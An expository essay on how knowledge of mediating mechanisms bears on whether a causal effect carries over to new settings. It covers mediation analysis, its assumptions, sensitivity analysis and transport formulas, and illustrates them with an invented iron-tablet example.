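# Mediating mechanisms as evidence that an effect will hold in new settings

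## Effects, settings and the variables in between

External validity is the degree to which a finding about cause and effect holds outside the setting that produced it. Officials may want to know whether a tutoring programme that raised exam results in another district would do the same in theirs, and toxicologists may want to know whether a substance that causes cancer in rats also causes it in humans. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, treats pilot welfare programmes and animal tests as instances of one problem. Researchers often cannot directly or fully study the population they care about, and it almost certainly differs from the one they did study in ways that affect the result.

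One common response is to ask how the treatment worked. Most treatments act through intermediate steps, which researchers call mediators. Officials who know these steps can check whether they would also occur in their own district, in the hope of avoiding a second experiment. Whether this check can replace an experiment depends on what "the same effect" means and which variables count as steps.

### Treatments, outcomes and settings

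The treatment is what someone changes, and the outcome is the result whose response researchers want to study. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe the standard definition of an effect, which gives each person two potential outcomes: Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because only one of the two outcomes happens for each person. Researchers therefore usually study the average causal effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over a whole population. When the outcome is a yes or a no, coded as 1 and 0, this average is the difference between two probabilities.

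Random assignment makes the average effect measurable because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the two groups are alike apart from it. Without random assignment, comparing groups can mislead. In Wang and colleagues' example of a job-training programme, better educated or more motivated people may be more likely to enrol, and they would also find work more easily without the training.

An average effect is always the average for a particular population in a particular place. The study setting is where researchers measured the effect, and the target setting is where someone wants to know whether it holds. In *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, Slough and Tyson (2025) define a setting to include both the attributes of the people and the features of their surroundings. They distinguish the setting from the research design, which is the comparison a study makes and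 how it measures the result. If a second study uses half the dose and a different test, its result may differ for reasons unrelated to the setting.

*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) lists four ways a study and its target can differ: the people, the surroundings, the treatment as delivered, and the outcome as measured. Most of the statistical methods it reviews correct only for differences between people and assume the other three are the same. That correction matters because trials often enrol unrepresentative groups. For example, African Americans are widely underrepresented in cancer trials, though their risk of many cancers is higher. But the correction doesn't account for other differences, such as a clinic with worse-trained staff. The tests a company runs on an AI system before release are also a different setting from the system's everyday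 use.

### An invented example: iron tablets in schools

The following example and its numbers are invented. A group of schools runs a lottery to decide which pupils receive iron tablets. The tablets are the treatment, and passing the end-of-year exam is the outcome. Iron relieves one common form of anaemia, a shortage of healthy red blood cells that leaves children tired, and tired children learn less. The tablets raise the share of children free of anaemia from 0.2 to 0.8. A second path runs through attendance. Teachers hand out the tablets in class, so the children who receive them come to school more often, which helps them to pass whether or not they are anaemic.

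| | Share free of anaemia | Chance of passing if anaemic | Chance of passing if free of anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without tablets | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| With tablets | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The chance of passing in each group is an average over the children with and without anaemia:

- with tablets: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62
- without tablets: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28

The total effect is the difference, 0.62 − 0.28 = 0.34. Out of every hundred children, 34 more pass if all receive tablets than if none do. Splitting the 0.34 between the two paths requires another calculation and more assumptions, including that nothing outside the example influences both anaemia and exam results. The lottery does not guarantee that assumption, because it determined who received tablets, not who had anaemia.

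### Mediators, moderators, confounders and mere correlates

A mediator is a variable that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Attendance and freedom from anaemia are both mediators.

A moderator changes the size or sign of an effect without lying on the path from treatment to outcome. *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* (Baron and Kenny, 1986) draws the classic distinction between moderators, which determine when an effect will hold, and mediators, which account for how or why it occurs. It cites an experiment in which loud noise harmed people's performance on a task only when the noise came without warning or regular rhythm. Predictability was the moderator because the harm depended on it but the noise did not produce it. Baron and Kenny complained that psychologists used the two terms interchangeably, and cited one article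 that called the same variable both a moderator and a mediator within a single paragraph.

Diet is a likely moderator of the tablets' effect, because children who already eat plenty of iron have little deficiency to correct. Knowing the mediator often helps researchers decide which moderators to look for. Once they know that the tablets work by relieving anaemia, they have an obvious reason to compare the diets in two districts, but not the age of the school buildings. The same quantity can also be both a moderator and a mediator at different times. A child's iron level before the handout moderates the effect, and the level afterwards mediates it.

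A confounder makes treatment and outcome go together for reasons other than the treatment's effect. If there were no lottery and parents bought the tablets themselves, richer parents would buy more tablets and also pay for more tutoring, so family wealth would be a confounder. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) proposes that a confounder is a pre-treatment variable that belongs to some minimal set sufficient for removing the bias. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would suffice. The paper explains that the older definition, any earlier variable associated with both the treatment and the outcome, is inadequate because adjusting for some of these variables creates bias where there was none.

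Other variables respond to the treatment and predict the outcome without affecting it. Anaemia makes the inside of the eyelid pale, so the tablets redden children's eyelids, and children with redder eyelids pass the exam more often. But reddening their eyelids with make-up would not help them pass.

Correlations alone cannot distinguish these cases. *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) examines how the link between two variables changes when an analyst adds a third, and finds that mediation and confounding are statistically identical. They can be separated only on conceptual grounds, by the direction of the causes. In *Tutorial In Modern Mediation*, MacKinnon draws a mediator as a chain, running from treatment through the third variable to outcome, and a confounder as a fork, running from the third variable to both of the others. Eyelid colour belongs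 to a fork in which anaemia is the common cause. To tell that from a chain, a researcher needs either background knowledge or an experiment that changes only eyelid colour.

### Causal diagrams and do(x)

Drawings of this kind have a precise meaning. In a causal diagram each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, attach to every variable an equation that fixes its value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the diagram. For the tablets (t), freedom from anaemia (m), attendance (a) and passing (y), the equations are

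m = f(t, u₁), a = g(t, u₂), y = h(m, a, u₃),

where the u's stand for everything left out. A missing arrow is a claim about the world. Here no arrow runs straight from tablets to passing, which amounts to saying that tablets affect the exam only through anaemia and attendance. The notation do(t = 1) stands for an intervention: delete whatever normally decides who gets tablets, set t to 1 for every child, and leave all the other equations as they were. P(y | do(t = 1)) is then the share of children who would pass if all of them received tablets. P(y | t = 1), without the "do", is the share who pass among those who happen to receive them. Under the lottery the two agree. If parents buy the tablets they come apart, because wealth is then at work in the second figure.

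Leaving the other equations alone means assuming that anaemia and attendance still affect exams in the usual way when someone intervenes on tablets. Extrapolation also requires at least some of the equations to stay the same from one district to the next.

### Four meanings of "the effect generalises"

The evidence needed to show that an effect generalises depends on what the claim means. It may mean that the effect has the same sign in the target setting, that it has the same size, that it is the same for each individual, or that its size in the target can be computed from known differences between the settings.

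Slough and Tyson call agreement in sign "sign-congruent" external validity and agreement in size "exact" external validity. Exact validity implies sign-congruent validity, but not the reverse. Social theories often predict only the sign of an effect. A school board with a budget usually needs to know the size as well, because gains of 0.34 and 0.01 have the same sign.

Whether an effect is the same size in two settings depends on the scale used to measure it. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* with data on drugs for high blood pressure. Without treatment, about 15 in 1,000 patients at mild risk of stroke would have one within five years, compared with about 200 in 1,000 at moderate risk. The drugs multiplied the risk by 0.6 in both groups, so on that scale the effect carries over perfectly. Measured as a difference, however, the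 risk fell by 6 in 1,000 in the first group and 80 in 1,000 in the second. Doctors would therefore have to treat 167 patients in the first group to prevent one stroke, but only 13 in the second.

The same problem arises with the tablets. They multiply the chance of passing by about 2.2. In a district where 0.56 of children pass without tablets, the same ratio would predict an impossible pass rate of 1.24, while the same difference would predict 0.90. Anyone who claims that an effect is the same size in two settings therefore has to specify the scale, which for the tablets will be the difference in pass rates.

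A drug can affect individuals differently even when average outcomes are the same with and without it. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. These results are consistent with the drug having no effect on anyone, or with it saving 10% of patients and killing another 10%.

With a yes-or-no outcome, the average effect equals the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm, as *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) sets out in connection with medical decisions. A child benefits if she passes with tablets and would fail without them. The share of such children cannot exceed the 0.62 who pass with tablets or the 0.72 who fail without them, and it cannot be lower than the average effect of 0.34. So between 34% and 62% of the children benefit, and correspondingly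 between none and 28% are harmed. The lottery cannot narrow these ranges further, but it does rule out an identical effect on every child, even in the study schools, because the average would then have been 1, 0 or −1. At most, the mixture of helped, harmed and unaffected children could carry over to new settings.

That mixture can change even when the average effect stays the same. In another of Mueller and Pearl's hypothetical trials, a drug raises survival by 28 percentage points among both women and men. They then add survey data on patients who chose whether to take it. The combined data imply that the drug saves 28% of women and kills none, but saves 49% of men and kills 21%. Someone who applied the women's trial result to men would predict the average effect correctly but miss the deaths the drug causes. The calculation assumes that patients respond to a drug in the same way whether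 they chose it or a trial assigned it to them, and Mueller and Pearl grant that clinicians rarely rely on this assumption.

The remaining meaning allows the effect to differ between settings so long as the difference is predictable. Pearl and Bareinboim speak of a "license" to carry an effect over: assumptions which, if true, allow researchers to compute the effect in the target from experiments in one population and mere observation in the other. The stroke figures give a simple case. In a population where nine patients in ten are at mild risk, the drugs should lower the average risk by 0.9 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 0.080 = 0.0134, or about 13 strokes per 1,000 patients, provided that they work equally well within each risk group there. (Doing the same with a mediator in place of a risk group is possible too, under stricter conditions.)

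Settings often differ in too many ways for such a calculation. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) try to predict how small loans would affect household revenues in Bosnia and Herzegovina from trials in six other countries. Interest rates, loan sizes and promotion all vary between the countries. Six sites allow at most five independent comparisons, but the analysis has nine site-level terms. At least four combinations of those terms therefore remain undetermined, however many households each trial enrols.

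In one of their examples, two features of a site may change the effect. One trial took place where both were absent and another where both were present, and the effect was 1.2 larger in the second. For a target site with both features at double strength, the effect must be 2.4 larger than in the first trial. For a target with only the first feature, any effect is possible, because the data don't show how the 1.2 divides between the two features. If we assume that neither feature can shift the effect by more than 1 in either direction, the effect at this target is between 0.2 and 1 larger than in the first trial, so the first feature must increase it.

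Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and checking how much each narrows the range. Knowledge of mediators can supply some of these assumptions. If tablets act only through anaemia and attendance, then a district feature that has no bearing on either, or on how they affect the exam, cannot change the effect, which leaves one fewer unknown.

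## Measuring how much of an effect runs through a mediator

The lottery in the iron-tablet example shows that tablets raise the pass rate by 0.34, but it doesn't show how much of that gain comes from relieving anaemia. Causal mediation analysis divides a total effect into an indirect effect, which runs through a chosen mediator, and a direct effect, which covers every other path. If the mediator is anaemia, the gain from better attendance counts as direct.

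### Controlled and natural effects

The definitions extend the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0). Let M(t) be the mediator value a person would have under treatment t, and let Y(t, m) be the person's outcome if someone set the treatment to t and the mediator to m. In the example, M is 1 for a child free of anaemia and 0 for an anaemic child. E is the average over the population.

The controlled direct effect, E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)], is the effect of the treatment when everyone's mediator is fixed at m. Tablets raise the chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.3 among anaemic children and from 0.6 to 0.7 among the others, so this effect is 0.10 for either value of m.

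There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables fixed cannot switch off the direct path. Nor can researchers find the mediated part by subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) gives a counterexample that can be adapted to the tablets. Suppose tablets never changed anyone's anaemia, and a child passed only if she took tablets and was free of anaemia. If half the children were free of it, the total effect would be 0.5, and the controlled direct effect with everyone anaemic would be 0. The difference of 0.5 would arise because the tablets helped only children without anaemia, not because any of the effect ran through anaemia.

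Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, and Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, instead let each person's mediator take the value it would naturally have under one of the two treatments:

natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))]

The natural direct effect is the gain from giving every child tablets while leaving her anaemia as it would have been without them. The natural indirect effect is the further gain from letting the tablets change her anaemia. The two add up to the total effect because Y(1, M(0)) cancels.

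Pearl illustrates the difference between controlled and natural direct effects with a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. If a patient takes aspirin only when he is on the drug, and the drug helps him only if he takes aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero because he would take no aspirin without the drug. The controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a positive dose is nonzero. A doctor deciding whether to put all patients on aspirin needs the controlled effect, while a manufacturer developing a version that causes no headaches needs the natural one, since its customers would still take aspirin for their other headaches.

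### The mediation formula

Nobody ever observes Y(1, M(0)), the result of a child who takes tablets but has the anaemia status she would have had without them. Under assumptions set out below, its average nevertheless follows from ordinary data:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y | t = 1, m] × P(m | t = 0)

This is the core of what statisticians call the mediation formula. It takes the pass rates of children with tablets and weights them by how common each anaemia status is without tablets. For the example this gives 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. The pass rate is 0.28 without tablets and 0.62 with them, so

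- the natural direct effect is 0.38 − 0.28 = 0.10
- the natural indirect effect is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24

About 71% of the total effect therefore runs through anaemia. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) point out in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* that when the mediator has only two values, the indirect effect is the treatment's effect on the mediator multiplied by the mediator's effect on the outcome. Tablets raise the share free of anaemia by 0.6, and freedom from anaemia raises the chance of passing by 0.4, so the indirect effect is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

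The split is this simple only because tablets and anaemia do not interact, so relieving anaemia adds 0.4 whether or not a child takes tablets. If 0.9 of the anaemia-free children with tablets passed, rather than 0.7, the total effect would be 0.50 and the indirect effect as defined above would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Measuring the indirect effect among children without tablets, as E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))], would give 0.24. Anaemia would account for 72% of the total effect on the first definition and 48% on the second. Both definitions are legitimate, so a "proportion mediated" is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

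### The assumptions behind the formula

Let C stand for background variables, such as age, that researchers measure before the treatment. If C matters, they apply the formula within each group of children who share the same C and then average the results across groups. Miles lists six assumptions that justify this.

1. Consistency: a child who takes tablets and is free of anaemia has the result Y(1, 1), however she came to be free of it.
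2. Positivity: among children with the same C, some take tablets and some do not, and both groups include children with and without anaemia.
3. Nothing unmeasured confounds treatment and outcome. Given C, Y(t, m) is independent of who takes tablets.
4. Nothing unmeasured confounds treatment and mediator. Given C, M(t) is independent of who takes tablets.
5. Nothing unmeasured confounds mediator and outcome. Among children with the same C and the same treatment, Y(t, m) is independent of who is anaemic.
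6. Cross-world independence: given C, Y(1, m) is independent of M(0).

Imai and colleagues derive the formula from a more compact condition, sequential ignorability. It requires the treatment to be as good as random given C, and the mediator to be as good as random given the treatment and C. They argue that this condition is easier to interpret than a statement about potential outcomes under different treatments. In a randomised trial, the two sets of assumptions are in practice equivalent.

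### Why a randomised treatment is not enough

The lottery guarantees assumptions 3 and 4, but not assumption 5. Diet, infections and family income still influence which children are anaemic, and some of these also influence exam results.

The resulting error can be large. In a modified version of the example, only family income affects exam results, and neither tablets nor anaemia has any effect. Half the children come from richer families and half from poorer ones.

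| | Richer children | Poorer children |
|---|---|---|
| Share free of anaemia without tablets | 0.4 | 0 |
| Share free of anaemia with tablets | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Chance of passing, with or without tablets | 0.8 | 0.2 |

As before, tablets raise the overall share free of anaemia from 0.2 to 0.8. Half the children pass in either case, so the total, direct and indirect effects are all zero. But a researcher who has not measured income would find these pass rates:

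| | Anaemic | Free of anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Without tablets | 0.425 | 0.8 |
| With tablets | 0.2 | 0.575 |

The mediation formula turns them into an indirect effect of +0.225 through anaemia and a direct effect of −0.225, which wrongly suggests that the tablets do equal harm in some other way. The tablets look harmful because the formula compares anaemic children who took them with anaemic children who didn't, and the first group are all poor while the second includes many richer children. Enrolling more children would make the estimates more precise but would not remove this bias. Robins and Greenland warned of it in 1992, when adjusting for the intermediate variable was the most common way to estimate direct effects.

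Measuring income would solve the problem here, but the problem is harder when the treatment itself changes the common cause. Suppose the tablets increase attendance and the schools also serve iron-rich lunches. The lunches relieve anaemia and the lessons help with the exam, so attendance is a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. To work out Y(1, M(0)), we would have to use each child's attendance with tablets for the effect of lessons, and her attendance without tablets for the effect of lunches. Even if we measured attendance perfectly, we would not know how these two values are related in the same child, so we could not determine the natural effects from the data without further assumptions. Miles stresses that even a well-run randomised experiment cannot rule out such variables.

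### The cross-world assumption

Cross-world independence relates M(0) to Y(1, m), which cannot both be observed in the same child at the same time, because M(0) requires withholding the tablets and Y(1, m) requires giving them. Pearl notes that measuring natural effects directly would require testing the same people with and without the treatment, and even that is not sufficient. A crossover trial gives each person the treatment and the control in turn, but Robins and Greenland showed that it still cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. It never combines the tablets with the mediator value the child would have without them. A neural network is easier to study because researchers can create this kind of combination by rerunning the network on the same input with part of its internal state copied from another run. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes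 cross-world independence as an assumption that randomisation cannot enforce and data cannot falsify.

Whether researchers should accept cross-world independence depends partly on which causal model they start from. In the equations for the tablets, background factors u₁, u₂ and u₃ influence anaemia, attendance and exam results. If these factors are independent, cross-world independence follows, because M(0) depends only on u₁ and Y(1, m) only on u₂ and u₃. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, contrast this model, Pearl's, with one by Robins that assumes independence only among variables that could occur together under a single intervention. Robins's model does not imply cross-world independence, so anyone who adopts Pearl's makes an untestable assumption by writing down the equations. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis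 with high-dimensional mediators* (2026) points out that, depending on the model, this assumption can fail even when the treatment affects no common cause of the mediator and outcome.

The original tablet figures show how much the estimate depends on the cross-world assumption. Suppose the other five assumptions hold. Then 70% of children would pass if they took tablets and were free of anaemia, 30% would pass if they took tablets and were anaemic, and 20% would be free of anaemia without tablets. The data do not show how many of those 20% are among the 70%; it could be all or none. Similarly, the 80% who would be anaemic without tablets must include at least a third of the 30%, and could include all of them. E[Y(1, M(0))] therefore lies between 0 + 0.1 and 0.2 + 0.3, and the indirect effect lies between 0.12 and 0.52. If we also assume that relieving anaemia never causes a child to fail,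 the upper limit drops to 0.32. The formula's answer of 0.24 falls inside both ranges, but the formula can give a single number only because it uses the cross-world assumption.

Even so, researchers widely use natural effects. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored* (2026) uses them as descriptive quantities but acknowledges that no experimental design can guarantee the assumption they rely on.

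### Interventional and separable effects

Researchers can avoid the assumption by estimating a different quantity, the interventional effect, also called a stochastic effect. It replaces each person's own M(t) with G(t), a random draw from the values that M(t) takes among people with the same C. The interventional indirect effect is E[Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))]. In the tablet example, every child would take the tablets and a second lottery would decide who is anaemic. The effect is the gain in the pass rate when that lottery leaves 80% of children free of anaemia instead of 20%, which is 0.24 whether or not cross-world independence holds. Researchers can also estimate this effect when the treatment changes a common cause of the mediator and outcome, provided they measure that cause.

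Nabi and Benkeser regard interpretation as the main drawback. The interventional effect describes what would happen if someone changed the mediator's distribution, which need not be how the treatment works, and doctors would rarely assign a mediator at random. The direct and indirect parts add up to the effect of a combined intervention on treatment and mediator, as *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) explains, and this sum does not generally equal the ordinary total effect.

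Miles raised the more serious objection that an interventional indirect effect can be non-zero even when the treatment affects nobody through the mediator. Suppose a school has two equally large groups of children. In the first, tablets cure everyone's anaemia, but anaemia makes no difference to the exam. In the second, children pass if they are free of anaemia and fail otherwise, but tablets never cure them. No child passes because tablets relieved her anaemia. But tablets raise the share of the school's children who are free of anaemia from 0 to 0.5. A lottery based on these shares would free half of the second group from anaemia, and they would pass, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

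If researchers could identify the two groups in advance, they could hold a separate lottery in each, and the effect would correctly come out as zero. They cannot do so in Miles's construction because the groups differ in how they respond to the treatment. He proves that the effect can come arbitrarily close to 1/4 or −1/4 under conditions that researchers would normally consider sufficient for estimating it.

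VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had already called such cases "extremely unusual" in 2017, in a passage that Miles quotes. The people whose mediator responds to the treatment would have to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles replies that excluding such cases requires an added assumption. If we assume only that the two groups overlap, the measure is zero when it should be but can still have the wrong sign. Most of the stronger assumptions that fix the sign also make the natural indirect effect estimable, which removes the reason for using a substitute. A study of the gender pay gap, *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024), accepts the criticism but argues that the measure may still be informative about populations. That seems right for a school board that can change anaemia rates by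 other means, but the objection still applies if the aim is to learn how the tablets worked.

A different approach splits the treatment instead of the mediator. The tablet programme consists of iron and a classroom handout, and a trial could deliver them separately. Some schools would hand out placebo tablets in class, which would encourage attendance without supplying iron. If iron affects the exam only through anaemia, and the handout never affects anaemia, the pass rate in those schools is the 0.38 that the mediation formula predicts for Y(1, M(0)). Effects defined this way are called separable effects. Nabi and Benkeser consider them credible for some carefully designed treatments, and more contentious where the components are hard to separate in practice. A parent's unemployment, for instance, has no obvious separate components. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural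 indirect effect* (2025) finds that the conditions usually imposed on average effects do not fully ensure a zero result when the mediator transmits nothing in any individual.

### How strong would a hidden common cause have to be?

Researchers who cannot rule out an unmeasured common cause can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn their conclusion. Imai and colleagues fit one linear equation for the mediator and another for the outcome, and define ρ as the correlation between the parts that the two equations leave unexplained. If sequential ignorability holds, ρ is zero. They then recompute the indirect effect for other values of ρ.

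They apply this to a 1997 experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order report were 0.54 points less tolerant of the Klan on a seven-point scale. The proposed mediator was how important they considered public order. Assuming sequential ignorability and no interaction, the indirect effect was −0.51, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.97 to −0.05. The interval for the total effect ran from −1.21 to 0.13, which includes zero, so the evidence seemed stronger for the indirect effect than for the total effect.

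The experimenters randomised the news report but only observed the attitude. Imai and colleagues find that the estimated indirect effect stays negative unless ρ is below −0.68. When they allow for sampling error, the confidence interval includes zero once ρ falls to −0.49. In their model, ρ² is the share of the unexplained variation in the mediator that a hidden variable accounts for, multiplied by the corresponding share for the outcome. A hidden variable would produce a ρ of −0.68 if, for example, it accounted for 68% of each and pushed them in opposite directions. Political ideology is an obvious candidate, but it probably pushes both the same way, since conservatives tend to care more about public order and, in some cases, have more sympathy for the Klan. Adjusting for ideology would then make the estimate more negative.

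This makes the study's conclusion fairly robust to one kind of error. However, the analysis assumes linear relationships and covers only common causes that precede the treatment, so it would miss a common cause like attendance in the school-lunch example. The data also contain no information about ρ, and if ρ could take any value between −1 and 1, the indirect effect could be any size. Judging which values are plausible therefore takes outside knowledge of the subject.

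### Manipulating the mediator, and the dispute over routine practice

Experimenters can also change the mediator themselves. A second trial might randomly assign both tablets and another cure for anaemia. This removes confounding between anaemia and exam results, but experimenters still need the first trial to learn how tablets normally change anaemia.

Even both trials together are not always enough to measure the indirect effect. In the school with two groups of children, one perfect experiment would show that tablets cure half of all children, and another that curing anaemia makes half of all children pass. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, though the true indirect effect is zero. Robins and Greenland showed that randomising both variables can separate direct from indirect effects if treatment and mediator never interact, but not if they do. The cure used in the second trial must also affect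 the exam only through anaemia. A deworming drug might not meet this condition, since it could improve attendance by relieving stomach pain. Attitudes and emotions are even harder to change in isolation.

Most published mediation analyses involve no such experiment. The usual method, which Baron and Kenny popularised, fits one regression of the mediator on the treatment and another of the outcome on both. The product of the treatment's coefficient in the first and the mediator's coefficient in the second estimates the indirect effect. Imai and colleagues prove that this estimate is valid under sequential ignorability if the treatment and mediator do not interact. In the example where only family income matters, the method estimates an indirect effect of 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.225, even though the mediator has no effect on the outcome.

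Bullock and Green (2021), in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, write that nearly every issue of the leading journals in social and personality psychology contains an analysis of this type. Statisticians have criticised its assumptions as implausible for decades, but researchers have largely ignored the criticism. Bullock and Green recommend implicit-mediation analysis, in which researchers randomly add or remove ingredients of the treatment and compare the total effects, without regressing the outcome on the mediator. The experiment with placebo tablets would be one example. It would show whether the iron matters, but attributing the difference to anaemia would still require an argument that iron does not help in other ways.

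Defenders of mediation analysis concede much of this. In *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011) agree that the common methods rest on untestable assumptions and are often inappropriate even when those assumptions hold. They add that randomising the mediator does not fully solve the problem. But they consider causal mechanisms too important to give up on, and they propose sensitivity analysis and research designs that need weaker assumptions. The two camps differ mainly on whether an estimate that depends on untestable assumptions is worth publishing. When researchers use the simple regression without sensitivity analysis, Bullock and Green have the better case, since even the defenders' own theorems show how easily that regression fails.

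### From one setting to another

Suppose researchers have overcome all these difficulties and know that 71% of the tablets' effect runs through anaemia. They still do not know what tablets would do in another district. Imagine one where anaemia has the same effect on exams and tablets the same direct effect, but malaria causes the anaemia and iron does not relieve it:

- study district: 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.10 = 0.34
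- target district: 0 × 0.4 + 0.10 = 0.10

The large mediated share made the result more fragile here, because the mediated part disappeared. Pearl gives a medical example in which, again, only the direct effect carries over. A contraceptive pill may cause blood clots directly, but it also prevents some by preventing pregnancies, which cause clots too. How many pregnancies it prevents depends on marital status and other social circumstances, but its direct biological effect should be much the same everywhere.

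The link from mediator to outcome can change too. In a US housing-voucher trial, Krasnova, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect effect, through aspects of neighborhood affluence and racial/ethnic composition*, estimated that similar changes in neighbourhood raised the rate of mood disorders among boys and, with much less certainty, lowered it among girls. To predict an effect in a new place, researchers need to know how the treatment changes the mediator there and whether the mediator still affects the outcome in the same way. Rudolph and Díaz (2021), in *Efficiently transporting causal (in)direct effects to new populations under intermediate confounding*, state as a separate assumption that the mediator's influence on the outcome stays the same. Researchers can test this assumption only if the outcome has also been measured in the new place.

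## Calculating an effect in a new setting from its mediators

Pearl and Bareinboim devised the selection diagram, a causal diagram that records the differences between two settings and the step of the causal process each difference affects. They also worked out when researchers can use such a diagram to compute the effect in the target setting from the study's results and some measurements in the target. The equation for this calculation is called a transport formula.

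### Selection diagrams

Researchers make a selection diagram by adding square nodes, labelled S, to a causal diagram that both settings share. A square points to a variable if the equation that determines it, or the distribution of its background factors, may differ between the settings. If the target district has malaria, as in the previous section's example, a square points to anaemia. If researchers draw no square pointing to the exam result, they assume that children with the same treatment, anaemia status and attendance pass equally often in both districts.

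Leaving a square off a variable therefore assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both populations. A researcher who knew nothing about the target would have to attach a square to every variable, and could then transfer nothing. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that drawing a selection diagram takes more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram of one population. However, a difference in how inclined people are to take the treatment is always harmless, because its square points to the treatment, and randomisation in the study has already removed the influence of such inclinations.

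### Age, language skill and a biological marker

Pearl and Bareinboim show with three examples that the correction depends on the causal role of the variable that differs. In each, researchers have run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York. In this illustration with invented numbers, the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.1 among people with a low value of a variable Z and by 0.3 among people with a high value. Half the people in Los Angeles have a high value, so the average effect there is 0.20. In New York, 80% have a high value.

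Suppose Z is age, and the cities differ only in how old their people are. The square points to age, and people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Researchers can then reweight the Los Angeles results by New York's ages:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome, and the sum runs over the values of z. The asterisk marks quantities from the target. The effect in New York is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.26.

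Now suppose Z is skill in English, which has no influence on treatment or recovery. It predicts the response to treatment only because it is correlated with age, which nobody measured. If New Yorkers are as old as people in Los Angeles but learn English earlier, the effect in New York is still 0.20, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, and skill depends on age in the same way in both cities, the effect differs. The figures for skill, treatment and recovery could be identical in the two cases, so a researcher can choose the right correction only by knowing why skill differs.

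In the last example, Z is a biological marker that the treatment changes and that affects recovery, so it is a mediator. Averaging the effects within each group gives the wrong total effect whatever the weights, because the treatment also moves people from one group to the other. For example, the tablets raise the chance of passing by 0.10 among both anaemic children and the others, so every weighted average is 0.10, but the total effect is 0.34.

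### Deriving the formula for a mediator

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) derives the correct formula for a mediator in three steps. The diagram has a square pointing to the mediator z but none pointing to the outcome.

1. Split the target population by its mediator values under the treatment. This is ordinary probability and needs no causal assumption: P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P*(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | do(x)).
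2. Replace P*(z | do(x)) with P*(z | x). This is valid if nothing in the target confounds treatment and mediator, because people who happen to take the treatment then have the same mediator values as people whom someone assigned to it.
3. Replace P*(y | do(x), z) with P(y | do(x), z), the result from the study. This is valid if the square has no remaining connection to the outcome once treatment and mediator are fixed.

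The result is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | x)

The calculation takes from the study the chance of the outcome for each combination of treatment and mediator, and from the new setting the mediator values of people with and without the treatment.

In the district with malaria, suppose the tablets raise the share of children free of anaemia only from 0.2 to 0.4, instead of from 0.2 to 0.8. The pass rates within each group come from the original lottery:

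- with tablets: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46
- without tablets: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28

The predicted effect is 0.18, about half of the 0.34 in the study district. To calculate this, the school board has to test the blood of some children who take tablets and some who don't, but it does not have to wait for exam results.

Unlike the mediation analysis of the previous section, this calculation doesn't need the cross-world assumption. It combines each condition, tablets or no tablets, only with the anaemia rates that occur under that condition, so it never uses Y(1, M(0)). Researchers can transfer a total effect without knowing how much of it is direct and how much indirect.

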